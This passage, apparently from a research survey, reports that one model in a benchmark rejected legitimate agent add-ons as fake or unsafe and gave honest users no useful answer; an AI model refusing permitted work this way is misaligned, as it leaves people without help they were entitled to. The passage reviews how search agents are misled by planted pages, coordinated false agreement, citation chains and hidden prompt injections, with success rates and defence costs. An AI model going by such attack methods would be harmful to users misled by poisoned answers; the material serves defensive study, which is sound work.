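| One search for the user's exact words | 90.5% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Up to three searches chosen by the model | 77.8% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
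| Deep research | 57.4% | 9.4% | 77.2% |

The deep research setup stopped most of the hidden instructions but still passed on most of the misinformation. When it could choose its own searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better than GPT-4.1-mini, with an overall attack success rate of 4.6%.

These percentages depend on how Dong and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if the planted page misled an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the same agent avoided the unwanted outcome without the page. The 90.5% is therefore not the failure rate for an arbitrary bad page. The test was lenient in other ways, since it used only one planted page and did not tailor it to any agent.

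Pages of this quality reach real search results even without a targeted attack. In a sample of 8,933 top-ranked results for ordinary questions, Dong and colleagues traced 380 (4.3%) to content farms and similar sites.

They also tested two defences. A reminder in the prompt that some websites may be unreliable had little effect. In the second defence, GPT-4.1-mini first inspected the search results and removed those it judged unreliable. This filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages and cut attack success by roughly half for two agents. GPT-4.1-mini could recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, yet it relied on such pages when answering a question.

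The filter would probably do worse against a careful attacker. Dong and colleagues reviewed its reasoning and found that it mostly caught poorly disguised pages, but they had not asked for disguise when generating the pages.

### Planted pages in every search

In SafeSearch, forcing the agent to search more made attacks less successful. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to make three searches, attack success was 49.9%, and with nine it was 36.7%. When they raised the search limit without requiring more searches, attack success stayed at about 74%, because the model usually stopped early.

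However, the planted page appeared only in the first search, so every extra search returned only real results. Extra searches help much less against an attacker who can place a result in every search. Luo and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack, Breadcrumbing, which adds one controlled entry to the results of every query and coordinates the entries across the whole search. They report that this raises attack success significantly.

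Suppose an agent makes five searches with ten results each. One page planted in the first search is 2% of what the agent retrieves. One page planted in each search is 10%, but the share matters less than how well the planted pages fit together. If the agent reads that a purifier is excellent and then looks for complaints about it, the attacker's next page can be a survey of owners that found none. If the agent then looks for laboratory tests, the next page can report test results.

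*EcoGEO* (2026) uses a similar simulation. For general follow-up queries, the agent receives nine real Google results and one planted page in fifth place. The simulation chooses the planted page from a pool of supporting pages by finding the one closest in meaning to the agent's query. A real attacker would need to guess those queries and rank for them, so this is an even stronger assumption than a single placement.

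### Forged authority, false agreement and citation chains

Chen and colleagues compared different ways of making a false recommendation look credible. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attacker tries to make the agent recommend a fictional product or service. Each of the 13 models answered every question once without an attack and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. They calculated the success rates from the 264 attacked cases.

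Three of the attacks changed text that a human visitor would not see on the page, and they rarely worked. Hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time, hidden false evidence 2.4%, and a false summary in the results list 1.2%. The other three used ordinary visible text:

- In the forged authority attack, one page that looks like a study or an expert's article replaced the top result.
- In the false agreement attack, three pages of different types, such as a review, a news article and a forum thread, replaced the top three results. They recommended the same product without mentioning one another.
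- In the citation chain attack, the top three results were an authoritative-looking page, a review that cited it and a forum thread that cited both.

The table shows six of the 13 models and the average for all 13.

| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | False agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
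| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 13 models | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The overall figures are low partly because they include the three attacks that rarely worked. A developer choosing Gemini-3-Flash should probably worry more about the 72.7% than the 31.4%. The citation chain's success also varied by subject, averaging 65.7% on the consumer technology questions and 18.2% on the finance questions across all models.

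An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it recommended the target, even with a caveat such as advice to consult a professional. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers and wrote the planted pages, which could have favoured it because it was also one of the models tested. Two checks suggest that this made little difference. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with every judgment on a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, and replacing a sample of the planted pages with ones written by Claude changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's results.

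Some attacks that failed by this standard still influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's goal compared with the same model's answer without an attack. In 15.0% of the failed citation chain attacks, the answer had moved by at least 0.3.

### More sources or more copies?

The false agreement attack could work because the model sees several sources, or just because it sees more planted text and fewer real results. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations on Gemini-3-Flash. The attack succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time with one, two and three distinct false sources. Repeating one institutional page two or three times made almost no difference, even though the copies also added planted text, so the increase seems to come from the apparent variety of sources.

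The position of the pages mattered much less. With three distinct sources, the attack succeeded 77.3% of the time when the pages were at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom, and these differences could be due to chance. An attacker may therefore only need to get several pages into the first ten results, in any position.

This experiment used one of the most vulnerable models, and others may respond to agreement differently. Kimi-K2.6 almost never accepted three agreeing pages, but it accepted the citation chain in 29.5% of cases. Removing duplicates would help only against copies, which were the weaker form of the attack.

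### Can a model review its own answer?

A system could ask the model to reread its answer and rate how credible it looks. Chen and colleagues tried this on the consumer technology questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini also rated the same answers, without being told whether there had been an attack.

| Answers | Rating by the model that wrote them | Rating by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
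| The attack failed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The attack succeeded | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The models overrated their own corrupted answers by 0.31 compared with the outside rating, but overrated the others by only 0.05. They still rated their answers lower when the attack had succeeded, so self-review provides some information. A second model separated corrupted answers from the others much better, but required another call. Both ratings measure whether an answer looks credible, not whether it is true.

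### Prompts that ask for scrutiny

Chen and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt on three models. The prompt instructed them to rank types of evidence, check whether web addresses were genuine, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat all retrieved text as potentially hostile.

| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | False agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
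| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 27.3% → 25.0% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 25.0% → 4.5% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

The prompt lowered the overall attack success rate by 6.8 to 11.4 percentage points, a useful gain for a few lines of text. With the prompt in place, the citation chain was the most successful attack on all three models, and its success rate on Gemini-3-Flash did not fall. The prompt calls for good evidence from several independent sources, which a citation chain appears to supply. The model cannot determine from the pages alone that one person wrote all three.

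The software around a model can affect attack success as much as the prompt does. Chen and colleagues ran the same models in a nearly standard installation of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents. The success rate of attacks with forged authority fell from 22.7% to 11.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but rose from 27.3% to 59.1% for Gemini-3-Flash. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model tested on its own will behave the same way inside a product. Chen and colleagues did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

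### Two robust models that failed in opposite ways

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini had the best results on the main questions, apparently for different reasons. Claude sometimes flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini made only 1.4 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training.

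They then asked both models which OpenClaw skill to install for each of ten tasks. A skill is an add-on that lets the agent do something new, such as book travel or run payroll, so following a bad recommendation can mean installing malicious software.

| Ten OpenClaw tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No attack: rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 | 0 |
| No attack: gave no useful answer | 10 | 0 |
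| False agreement: recommended the attacker's skill | 0 | 10 |

Claude resisted every attack, which would have earned it a perfect score if the test had measured only attack success, but it also failed every honest user. GPT-5.4-mini answered all the honest questions well but recommended a fabricated skill in every attack, with the command to install it. If it had been relying on its training to recognise established products, that would explain the reversal, since its training probably contained little about OpenClaw skills.

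Claude's false rejections were specific to OpenClaw. It wrongly rejected nothing in three clean cases with another agent framework or in eight with ordinary developer tools. The risk of the task also seemed to matter. Chen and colleagues rewrote four of the tasks so that the agent could only read information, for instance reporting flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude then no longer rejected OpenClaw, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. GPT-5.4-mini failed more broadly, accepting 17 of 18 fabricated skills across three frameworks. The newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

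### Why more verification rarely corrected the answer

Asking an agent to verify its sources helps only if the agent checks them and then changes its conclusion. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, recorded both steps in a benchmark called HAE-GEO. Its agents searched a fixed collection of 72,039 real web pages about consumer products and 770 planted pages promoting fictional brands. The planted pages had to compete for a place in the search results, and Bi and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent saw the fictional brand.

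Each brand appeared in three versions of the attack with the same number of planted pages. In the first, the pages contained only the claim that the brand was good. The second placed the claim inside buying guides and rankings, and the third added ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback. The table shows how often four of the ten models recommended the brand, without and with a prompt that urged caution.

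| Model | Plain assertion | Buying guides and rankings | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

These models are newer than most of those in SafeSearch and SearchGEO, but they were still vulnerable. The rates are not comparable with SearchGEO's, partly because the two tests used different questions and pages. Developers have also released newer models since the HAE-GEO tests, so these percentages may not describe current products.

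Bi and colleagues counted an agent as having verified a brand if it searched for independent evidence about it and then opened a new page that the attacker did not control. Agents did this in about 2% of runs without the cautious prompt and 17% with it. The 17% rate was the same for all three versions of the attack, but checking helped less against apparent corroboration, which raised recommendations of the brand to 38.6%, from 28.6% for plain assertions.

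Agents that had accepted the brand seem to have hardly ever gone back to check it, but they usually corrected themselves when they did. This differs slightly from Bi and colleagues' conclusion that verification rarely turned into recovery. By one of the benchmark's counts, agents given the cautious prompt visibly accepted the brand before the final answer in 331 runs. They accepted the brand and then verified it in only 23 runs, and dropped it in 17 of those. This reading is tentative because 23 runs is a very small number and an agent can accept a brand without writing it down.

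Verification is also hard when the brand does not exist, because honest pages are unlikely to warn about a fitness tracker that someone recently made up. The agent then has to treat the lack of independent evidence as a reason for doubt, which would be sensible for a supposedly famous product but unfair to one that is really new.

With the cautious prompt, turning on the reasoning mode lowered the rate at which models recommended the fictional brands from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. The cautious prompt made answers under attack slightly less useful for all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 2.

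### True evidence for a different question

All the planted pages described so far contained something false, so a perfect fact-checker could have caught them. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted only true statements. One of their questions is which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture in a year when the presenters first announced the wrong one. The planted document correctly answers a related question, which film they announced first, and a careless agent copies that answer.

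Zhang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of 100 questions and ran each question three times. The planted documents lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for research tasks, had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on one set. It gave the neighbouring answer in 27.0% of those runs.

The effect was uneven, and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same set. In 100 examined runs per model, Tongyi opened a planted document in 74 and Gemini in two, although the documents had appeared in both models' search results. On another set, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it had used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

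As a defence, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the original question's conditions and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports. The share of runs giving the planted neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so some runs that no longer gave the planted answer must have given another wrong one.

A manufacturer could exploit this without lying. Its page might accurately explain why its purifier is the best choice for large houses and still appear in searches about small flats. Neither a credibility score nor a filter for false claims would give grounds to reject the page. The system would have to compare the conditions in the evidence with those in the question, in this case the size of the home.

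### What a count of sources is worth

Requiring several sources is a reasonable rule when the sources really are independent. In that case, each new report changes the odds that a claim is true:

odds after n reports = odds before × rⁿ

Here r is how many times more likely a source is to publish the report if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose r is 3 and a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 27, raising them to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

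If one honest person wrote all three reports, the second and third add no evidence, and the claim has only a 25% chance of being true. If an attacker wrote them and would have published them whether or not the claim was true, r is 1 and the chance is still 10%. The three pages can look identical in all these cases, so a system that counts them as three independent sources will give a 75% chance to a claim that has a 10% chance of being true, and it will become more confident with every page the attacker adds.

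Counting websites instead of pages only makes the attacker pay for more websites. An independence check would have to establish several things about the pages that agree:

- Different people control the publishers. Luo and colleagues suggest looking at links between publishers.
- The pages did not all appear as part of one campaign. Luo and colleagues suggest using page histories and the dates on which pages first appeared.
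- Each source learned the fact for itself, for example by testing the product, and did not repeat another source.

A system could start on the last point by following each page's references and counting only the pages at the beginning of a chain. The citation chain in SearchGEO would then count as one source, but the false agreement attack would still count as three because its pages don't mention one another. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking where claims come from and checking whether sources are independent, but the defences they tested were a prompt and a standard software set-up.

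Each of these signals can also mislead. Honest reviewers often publish on the same day because a manufacturer has set a release date, and an attacker can spread pages over several months. Ownership records would not help against someone who comments on three established forums, because different companies own them.

A cautious system could treat agreeing pages as one source until it has evidence that they are independent. In the earlier example with ten documents and divided reviewers, the attacker's three pages for Model X would then have counted as one vote. Each pair of honest reviews for Models A, B and C would also have counted as one, leaving five purifiers tied.

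## Observations of real publishers, live web pages and deployed systems

The simulated searches were run on the assumption that a planted page would appear in the results. Observing the live web can help test that assumption by counting manipulated pages and recording which publishers deployed systems cite. Other researchers have compared models' ratings of publishers with those of human experts, or asked commercial chatbots about false claims. Researchers control far less in observational studies than in experiments, so these studies are better for measuring a problem than for explaining it.

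### Models' ratings of news publishers

A developer who wants a credibility score for every news site can buy ratings from human experts or ask a language model for them. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) notes that expert rating is slow and expensive.

In an early test from 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer had ChatGPT rate news outlets, including satirical and non-English ones. According to *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 would mean no relation.

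If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that ChatGPT and the experts ranked about 69% of random pairs of outlets in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing. Such ratings might help sort a long list, but they would often be wrong about which of two pages to trust.

That result is for a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* compares models with two rating organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, on a sample of 2,302 outlets. It examines how the models reach their judgments as well as whether they agree with the organisations. A model that saw the organisations' published ratings in training could repeat them accurately and still be unable to judge a site that nobody has rated.

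Comparisons of this kind can include only outlets that experts have rated, which excludes an attacker's new website and most small blogs. Even a very high correlation would therefore be weak evidence about the sites that a search agent most needs help judging.

A model's judgments may also depend on the language of the question. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The study did not test ratings of publishers, but a model that rates sources could well have the same bias.

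### Which publishers the systems cite

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, measured how much deployed systems rely on sites where outsiders can easily publish. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, 20 questions about each of nine Japanese and five American political parties. Asking each question five times produced 4,200 answers, all from 4 September 2025.

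They then sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be to place content there:

- Low-barrier sites are those where users or owners publish freely, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs.
- Medium-barrier sites belong to news media and to companies with an editorial process.
- High-barrier sites belong to universities and governments.

The party's website and its rivals' websites formed two more groups. Two language models classified each site from its address and registration record, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

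Depending on the model, 61% to 63% of citations for Japanese parties led to the party's own website, compared with 27% to 44% for American parties. Gemini cited low-barrier sites most often, in 19.9% of its citations for Japanese parties and 30.9% for American ones. The paper's introduction gives the general low-barrier share as about 30%, but the detailed results support that figure only for Gemini on American parties. For GPT-5 on Japanese parties, the share was 7.2%.

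The follow-up study, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026), used 3,861 answers from May 2026. Low-barrier sites made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations for both American and Japanese parties. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 12.9% for American parties and 17.2% for Japanese ones. These figures are lower than those from 2025, but they don't establish a trend because the questions and the Gemini model had changed. Describing the user to the system as progressive, conservative or uninformed made almost no difference to the sources it cited.

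The follow-up also concludes that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. In answers about the Republican Party, the party's own website supplied 0.9% of the citations from Claude and Gemini and 10.3% of those from GPT-5. For the other four American parties together, the figures were 21.3% for Claude, 19.8% for Gemini and 86.8% for GPT-5. But three of those four parties are small, and the 2025 study found relatively few official citations for both major parties. How much others write about a party may matter more than whether it is in power.

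It is harder to tell whether the search or the model causes the differences between systems. The companies do not disclose which search engines their products use, so Mochizuki and colleagues ran comparison searches through Brave, an independent search engine. For questions about the Republican Party, the share of official pages in Claude's citations differed from the share in Brave's results by an average of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 22.4 points for GPT-5. Official pages were scarce in the search results for Claude and Gemini, and the researchers suspect that these models write queries that fail to find them. GPT-5 may choose its sources more strictly, or OpenAI may use a search engine that returns different pages.

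Both studies measured exposure to attack but did not look for actual attacks. Many low-barrier pages are reliable. Because the classification is by domain, even a party's own post on X presumably counts as low-barrier. The classification could also mistake a fake newspaper for a real one, because the two can look alike. The Doppelganger influence operation used more than 700 fake news websites that imitated the design of genuine media.

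The share of citations may also overstate the influence of low-barrier pages. In most of the comparisons, the answers matched the text of these pages less closely than the text of the parties' own websites.

### Instructions found in live pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched public web pages for indirect prompt injections. They scanned about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as different wordings that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and then reviewed the matches by hand, mostly in groups.

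Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. The phrases used to find them also matched more than 10,000 pages without an injection, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. A filter that rejected every page containing one of these phrases would therefore have been wrong slightly more often than right.

The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The table shows the injections' apparent aims. The counts overlap because some injections had more than one aim.

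| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets from the system | 13 | 10 |

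Much of this is website owners trying to keep AI systems away. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written 80.6% of the injections, and visitors had added only 1.8%, in places such as forum comments. Promotional injections, the type most relevant to search agents, were fairly rare. One site accounted for 541 of them, which contained instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other.

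Human readers would see almost none of this text. About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as page metadata, code comments and server response headers. Another 2,703 were in the body of a page but hidden, for instance by tiny type or text in the colour of the background. Only 236 were visible to visitors. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

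The researchers then tested 100 injections on 13 models, which had to summarise four versions of each page. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code and 0.2% with the server's full response. The HTML and the full response were often too long for a model to process, so in some runs the model appeared to resist the injection only because it failed to produce a summary. Small models followed the instruction most often, in 8.0% of runs with plain text.

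Plain text may be riskier because it no longer shows that an instruction was hidden. A system that converts pages to text should probably check for hidden passages first. The 3.9% may also be too low for instructions that survive conversion, since conversion normally removes headers and comments, including any injections in them.

These rates are far below those in SafeSearch, where every planted page had already misled a small model. Most injections on the live web are crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

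Eight pages in a million is a lower bound. A keyword search misses disguised instructions and most instructions in languages other than English, and Common Crawl does not capture pages that a site shows only to AI agents. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, so the number may also have grown. The larger omission is text that contains no instruction, such as the recommendation for a nonexistent restaurant in the WARP experiment. That recommendation would not have matched any of the 3,963 phrases, and nobody seems to have counted such planted claims across the web.

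### Asking chatbots about false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat them. It also sells reliability ratings of news sources, so it has a commercial interest in finding that chatbots handle sources badly.

Each audit uses ten false claims from NewsGuard's database. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), the testers present each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Testing 11 chatbots this way produces 330 answers.

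| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 11 | more than 28% | – |

The first and third rows come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and from a passage of the same audit quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The July figures are from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and the latest rate is from the January edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 with the same 11 chatbots, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

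Chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier, but they had also stopped refusing to answer. If all their other answers rejected the false claims, correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also given the chatbots web access, and that both changes improved some answers but spread more misinformation in others.

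The failure rates also vary a lot from month to month. If refusals count as failures, the chatbots failed 40% of the time in June 2025 and 25% in July. With only ten claims, a few that are unusually hard to check can change the overall rate.

Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder gives error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025. Each rate is based on 30 answers, so they correspond to three errors for Claude and five for Gemini.

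Language made a larger difference. In the seven-language audit by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (*AI Misinformation Monitor*, 2025), chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese.

Some of the false claims come from networks of websites that suit machine readers better than human ones. Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, tested chatbots on stories from fake local newspapers that a former Florida deputy sheriff had created from Moscow. In 570 tests, the chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time and sometimes cited the fake newspapers as authorities. NewsGuard has since documented Russian networks that deliberately target AI models, and networks of this kind can easily make a false claim look corroborated.

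In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots, with ordinary search engines for comparison. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the chatbots, and NPR judged the answers. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

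On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a story unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Bing's debunked fewer than half.

Such answers can be hard to judge. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI said that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. NPR did not count this as a successful debunking, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped reading before then.

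The supply of good sources appears to matter, as it did in the experiment with invented power stations. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give false information more often when reliable pages on a subject are scarce. But publishing a correction does not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about false claims and received misinformation both before and after it published articles on those claims.

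All of these tests use questions about known falsehoods, which are a small part of what people ask. Google objected to NPR that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit that used more ordinary questions. Researchers asked six commercial chatbots about fresh news and found large regional differences in accuracy and much worse results when the question itself was flawed.

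### What the companies disclose

NPR asked the companies to comment on its results. OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, including that they should focus on evidence from reliable sources. Anthropic said it designs Claude to give reliable information and to note when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint. Microsoft said its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Meta cited its training data filtering and safety training.

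These statements describe goals and general precautions, but not how a product rates a publisher, what score would exclude a page, or whether the system tests its own search queries. So an outside researcher can't tell from them whether a product uses any of the checks in the laboratory studies.

The companies can also change a product after a test. By the time NPR published its results, Bing no longer showed an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft. This protects users from those errors, but it does not show that similar questions would get better answers.

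### Why a false answer does not identify the fault

Suppose a chatbot had blamed Ukraine for shelling the monastery. It might have written a search query that assumed Ukraine was responsible, so the search returned mostly propaganda. Or the query might have been neutral, but the search engine ranked the propaganda first. A source check might have given a fake newspaper a high score, or there might have been no source check. The chatbot might also have read an accurate report and still accepted the question's premise, or answered from what it had learned in training.

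Citations provide only limited evidence of why an answer failed, because they usually omit the pages that the system retrieved and rejected. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story. Those sources may have misled the model, or accurate pages on those stories may have been scarce.

A correct answer is just as hard to interpret, because the product may have detected a manipulated page or the search may never have returned one.

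A controlled attack on a real product would answer some of these questions, but none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tests a poisoning attack on a commercial product from beginning to end. Their search covered work from January 2023 to September 2026 and excluded company blogs and news reports, so it may have missed tests that companies ran.

Researchers could run a live test fairly safely by publishing pages about a harmless fictional product on websites they own. Once search engines had indexed the pages, the researchers would ask commercial research agents for recommendations. They would measure how often the agents cite the pages and how often the pages change the answer, and the test would include the step that simulations skip. The researchers would still need the company's records of the queries it sent and the pages it rejected to find out which check had failed.

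## Measured costs: computation, delay and rejected good material

When a company adds a check to a search product, the check runs on every question, including the great majority that nobody is attacking. It uses computing time, costs money, and rejects some good material by mistake.

### How the work grows

Ordinary RAG needs one call to a language model, however many documents it retrieves. RobustRAG's keyword method and ReliabilityRAG both have the model answer from each document separately, so k documents require k calls, plus one more for the final answer.

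ReliabilityRAG also tests every pair of answers for contradictions. With one answer per document, k documents require k(k − 1)/2 tests, which is 45 for 10 documents, 190 for 20 and 1,225 for 50. The sampling version avoids this growth because its 20 samples need only 20 separate answers and at most 190 tests, even if the search returns hundreds of documents.

| Method, with ten documents | Language-model calls | Comparisons between documents |
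|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | None |
| GuardRAG | 1 | 45 distances between vectors |
| TrustRAG | 3 | Clustering and a test for shared wording |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 11 | None |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11 | 45 entailment tests |

A deep research agent incurs this overhead in every round. Answering separately from ten documents in each of 30 searches would take 300 extra calls. Query anchoring with embeddings would need only 30 comparisons with the stored root question and no extra calls.

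Calls are a crude unit because they vary in length. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for the memory of language-model agents, counts tokens instead:

token overhead = tokens used by the defence / tokens used by the undefended agent

Injection detection in the power station experiment had an overhead of about 0.69. The study does not report overhead in seconds, because providers' rate limits inflate running times, or in dollars, because prices change.

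Suppose each of ten documents has 100 tokens, and the question and instructions together have 50. Ordinary RAG reads 1,050 tokens. Answering from each document separately means reading the question and instructions ten times, for a total of 1,500 tokens. If a final call includes all ten documents again, along with the question and instructions, the total is 2,550. The system then makes 11 times as many calls but reads only about 2.4 times as many tokens.

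### Measured times and prices

Shen and colleagues timed ReliabilityRAG on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The table gives median seconds per question over 100 questions from RealtimeQA. The rows with 50 documents use the sampling version.

| Model and documents | Ordinary RAG | ReliabilityRAG | Time for separate answers | Time for contradiction tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
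| Mistral-7B, 10 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 50 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B, 50 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

With Mistral and ten documents, the defence needed 11 calls but took only 3.6 times as long as ordinary RAG, because a GPU can process many short requests together. The contradiction tests took hardly any time.

The listed stages don't fully explain the totals. With Mistral and 50 documents, the stages add up to 0.66 seconds including the final answer, half of the measured 1.32 seconds. Medians need not add up exactly, but this gap is large. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the separate answers, though it might miss subtler attacks.

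Zhou and colleagues timed TrustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B on H100 GPUs. They give no unit for their times, so only the ratios are usable. Clustering alone took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary RAG, and the version with three model calls took 2.1 to 2.3 times as long. RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long, which suggests that its calls ran one after another.

Jiao and colleagues used two RTX 4090 consumer GPUs. Their comparison includes InstructRAG, which prompts the model to reason about which documents are useful.

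| Defence | Seconds per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG | 1.6 | 1,466 |
| GuardRAG | 7.7 | 408 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11.3 | 1,979 |
| RobustRAG | 12.0 | 1,476 |

GuardRAG used the fewest tokens but took almost five times as long as InstructRAG. GuardRAG makes no extra model calls, so the cause of the delay is unclear.

ReliabilityRAG took 11.3 seconds here and 0.61 seconds in its developers' test with Mistral and ten documents. The two teams used different GPUs and may also have used different models or grouped the calls differently. The 18-fold difference is a good reason not to rank defences using times from different papers.

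Hwang and colleagues published costs for RA-RAG, which estimates how reliable each source is. They compared the cost of querying every source with the cost of working down the list of sources until four had provided an answer. Both costs are for GPT-4o-mini at its price at the time.

| Sources | Calls, all sources | Calls, stopping at four answers | Cost, all sources | Cost, stopping at four answers | Accuracy, all sources | Accuracy, stopping at four answers |
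|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.87 | $0.00048 | $0.00046 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
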